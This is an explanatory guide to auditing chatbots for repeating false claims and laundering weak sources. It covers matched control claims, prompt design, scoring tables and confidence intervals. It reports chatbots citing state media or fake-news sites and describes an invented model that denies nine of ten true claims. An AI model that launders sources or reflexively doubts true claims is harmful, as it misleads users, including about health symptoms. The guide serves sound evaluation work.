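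Chatbots have also handled the same story differently. When NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than from audited data. DeepSeek and Copilot gave no reason for doubt when NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin. DeepSeek gave the false figure and cited Russian state media, while Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets.

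### Choosing the claims

An auditor should start with a set of false claims, some with many published corrections, some with only a few, and some with none. On the day of the test, the auditor records how many pages repeat each claim and how many reliable pages reject it. Reporting the failure rate separately for each group lets readers tell a change in the model from a change in the web.

Claims with no published corrections are the most revealing but the hardest to obtain. Inventing one and posting it publicly can do harm, as the *Cureus* article shows, even though Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients first. A developer can avoid this by connecting the model to a private search index that contains the invented documents. An outside auditor who can't do this can use real rumors on the day they appear, as Full Fact did.

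The audit also needs true claims as controls. Each should match a false claim in subject, strangeness and number of available sources. A good match for bixonimania is the Jellinek sign, a darkening of the eyelids in people with an overactive thyroid, which Banchhor and colleagues mention in the same discussion. It is real, but it is obscure and sounds just as invented. If all the controls were famous facts, a model could do well by doubting anything obscure.

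Some of the test claims should stay secret. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had shared with the company, and Google updated some of its answers. Repeating the same queries would show an improvement even if neither system had become better at handling sources.

### Asking the questions

Each claim needs at least two prompts. A neutral one asks whether something happened, and a leading one assumes that it did, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" For claims about health or products, a third prompt should describe the user's problem without naming the claim, with a fixed set of follow-up answers. Osmanovic Thunström used this approach to elicit the diagnosis of bixonimania.

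The auditor starts a new conversation for every prompt and records the date, language, product, model version and whether search was on. Results can change within weeks. In the Washington Post's first round of tests, Claude used voter guides from nonprofit organizations, but by the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief.

Where possible, the auditor should also save the model's search queries, the pages each search returned and the pages the model cited. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced these separately for five models that answered questions about the 2026 Senate races. If a search returns only bad pages, the developer has to improve the search. If it returns good pages and the model relies on a bad one, the problem is how the model weighs sources, and laboratory tests can examine that more closely.

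The auditor then enters the same questions in an ordinary search engine, as a baseline for what users would have found without the model. NPR's rule, under which a results page passes if it has one good link, is a reasonable start, but the auditor should also score the first relevant link, since people are most likely to read that one.

### Scoring repetition and sources separately

Every answer gets two scores. The first records whether the model repeats the claim as true, rejects it, leaves it open, or declines to answer. The second records what the reader learns about the source.

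| What the answer tells the reader about the source | If it repeats the false claim as true |
|---|---|
| Names the source and explains its weakness | An error, but not laundering |
| Names the source without comment | Laundering, if an ordinary reader would take the source for a reliable one |
| Names no source | Laundering |
| Names a better source than the real one | Laundering of the worst kind |

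Even AI products that display links often make claims without naming a source. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims had no citation.

The scorer should also note where a warning appears. A warning in the first sentence changes how people read the rest of the answer, but they may stop reading before they reach one in the sixth paragraph. Two people should score each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed.

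### What 18 repetitions in 200 prompts show

Suppose that a model repeats a false claim as true in answer to 18 of 200 prompts, a rate of 9%. A different set of 200 prompts would have given a slightly different number. For a proportion p from n independent prompts, a standard 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.09 and n = 200, this gives a range of 5.8% to 13.8%. Another model that repeated 12 false claims (6%) might be no better.

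Suppose also that three of the 18 answers explained that the claim came from a single unreviewed paper, while the other 15 called that paper "research" or gave no source. The repetition rate is 9%, and the laundering rate is 7.5%. A developer who taught the model to describe its sources properly could reduce the laundering rate to zero without changing the repetition rate.

The interval is too narrow if several prompts concern the same claim, because a model that falls for a claim in one wording will often fall for it in another. With m prompts per claim and a correlation of ρ between their results, the 200 prompts are worth only

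200 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, two prompts on each of 100 claims are worth 133, and the interval widens to about 5% to 15%. Ten prompts on each of 20 claims are worth only 36, and the interval becomes 3% to 23%. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore add claims rather than wordings.

NPR's audit tested each chatbot with 30 prompts about 15 stories. Even if the prompts had been independent, a chatbot that debunked the story in 23 of 30 responses would have a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 88%. That is enough to show that it usually debunked such stories, but not to rank it above a chatbot that did so in 20.

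Suppose the search engine used as a baseline failed on 30 of the same prompts, compared with the model's 18, and both failed on 12. The model did worse than the search engine on six prompts and better on 18. If the two were equally good and the prompts independent, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. So this model improves on ordinary search overall, but the six prompts on which it did worse are worth examining closely, because a user would have been better off using the search engine.

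### Catching a model that doubts everything

An audit that uses only false claims gives a perfect score to a program that answers "There is no evidence for that" to every question. Adding true claims reveals the problem, because the program denies those too. In an invented example, three models each answer 200 prompts about false claims and 200 about matching true ones.

| Model | Repeats the false claim | Confirms the true claim | Difference |
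|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 (9%) | 184 (92%) | 83 points |
| B | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) | 8 points |
| C | 44 (22%) | 190 (95%) | 73 points |

B refuses to confirm nine out of ten true claims, so a user learns almost nothing from its denials, even though it has by far the best score on false claims. A patient who asked B about the Jellinek sign would probably hear that it doesn't exist, and might ignore a symptom of thyroid disease. The difference in the last column is zero for any model that treats true and false claims alike, whether it confirms all of them or none. By that measure C is far more useful than B, even though C confirms false claims rather readily.

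The auditor should report both rates as well as the difference, because the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Leaving a true claim about a politician unconfirmed for a day does little damage, but the same delay for a true drug warning could be worse than repeating a false one.

Leading questions need their own controls. If every leading question in the audit assumes something false, a model can succeed by learning to reject the assumption whenever a question begins with "why". The controls are leading questions with true premises, such as "Why does an overactive thyroid sometimes darken the eyelids?", which a good model should just answer.

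An audit of how well a model warns readers about partisan sites also has to include answers that cite ordinary local papers, and count how often the model warns about those. Only one of about 81 answers in the Politico Magazine audit identified a partisan site, and a developer might respond by training the model to attach a warning to every local news site. The score on partisan sites would rise to 100%, but the warnings would not help readers tell the Kalamazoo Beacon from a real newspaper.
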